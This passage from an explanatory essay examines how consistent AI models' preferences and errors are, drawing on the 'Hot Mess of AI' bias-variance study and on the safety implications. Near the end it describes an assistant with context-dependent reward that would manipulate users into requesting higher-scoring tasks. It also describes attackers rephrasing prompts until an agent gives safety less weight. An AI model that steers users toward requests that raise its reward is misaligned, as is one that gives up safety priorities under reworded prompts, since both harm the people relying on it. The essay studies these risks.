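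Andrews doesn't try the penalties on a model, but some of the work he cites suggests that training can improve consistency. Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, not for consistency, and its probabilities still became harder to exploit. This is an example of the pressure from a model's makers that Grace describes, but it involved beliefs, not tradeoffs. A model can also score high on one consistency test and still be inconsistent elsewhere. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 out of 1 on budget tests with two goods, yet a decoy could change the same model's hiring choices.

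### Whether capable models make more consistent errors

In the experiments described earlier, extra reasoning usually made models' preferences more consistent, while larger models weren't reliably better. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a related question: when a model fails, does it fail the same way every time? They split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

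error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 10, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the long attempts, although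 they were about as accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the inconsistency, since some questions may have more wrong answers that a long argument can support.

Model size had mixed effects on consistency. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

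In a test with o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If bias² is 1 and the variance of single answers is 4, error-incoherence (variance as a share of bias² plus variance) is 80% for single answers, 50% for averages of four and 20% for averages of 16. But an agent can't average over several attempts once it has taken an action it can't undo, such as sending money.

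RobertM objects that variance can make up a high share of a model's error even when the model makes very few errors. If a small model has a bias² of 5 and a variance of 5, and a larger one has a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.9, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, although the larger model's variance is less than a fifth of the smaller one's. A member of the research team replied that the original term, "incoherence," had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

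For the question of collapse, the bigger problem is that the study measures how repeatable a model's answers are, not whether its tradeoffs shift. A model that always chose the P-bet but always priced the $-bet higher would give perfectly repeatable answers even though its tradeoffs shifted between choosing and pricing, while a model with one fixed utility function and a lot of random noise would give inconsistent answers. The measure also requires a correct answer, which most questions about preferences don't have.

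The failures that the hot mess paper measures could have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) separates models that lose track of an instruction, models that fail to look for information they need, and models that weigh their values badly. It proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision. If the model then acts correctly, it probably weighs its values well and had lost track of the instruction. The post predicts that losing track is the most common cause in long tasks, but it reports no test.

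### What shifting tradeoffs mean for safety

Whether an agent's choices fit one utility function does not determine whether it is safe. Hägele and colleagues think their results are a reason to raise the odds of AI failures that resemble industrial accidents, relative to failures in which an AI steadily pursues a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

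Shifting tradeoffs could protect people from some harmful plans. Suppose a plan takes 20 steps, and each step carries a 5% chance that the agent's tradeoffs shift enough to make it abandon the plan. If the shifts are independent, the agent will finish the plan only about 36% of the time. But this protection is unreliable because notes from earlier steps could keep the agent following the plan, the agent could try again, and some harmful acts take only one step.

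Context-dependent goals can also create a danger of their own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant whose reward R depends on both the situation s and the context c, such as the user's current request. If it cares about its total reward over time, its utility is

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

An AI agent that got ten points for writing a summary and two for fixing a bug would have an incentive to persuade its user to ask for summaries. Its goals would change with every request, but a single utility function would still cover all of them.

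They suggest removing the incentive by giving the assistant preferences only among outcomes that involve the same sequence of requests. It would try to do each task well but have no preference about which tasks it gets. This approach deliberately uses the gaps in preferences discussed in the last section, and they say it is unclear how to build it into systems at scale.

Shifting tradeoffs also make testing less useful. A developer who finds that an agent puts safety well ahead of speed in one set of prompts can't assume it will do so when a customer words the task differently. Attackers can exploit this by trying many wordings until the agent gives safety less weight. The developer may be able to restore the original priority with better instructions, but another user's prompt can shift it again.

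Training a model to be consistent would make it easier to predict and harder to manipulate through its inconsistencies. It could also make a bad objective more dangerous, because the model would stop working against itself. Grace compares inconsistent agents to a company that keeps replacing its chief executive, with each new one undoing the last one's plans. Such a company wastes a lot of effort, which is good only if its plans are harmful.
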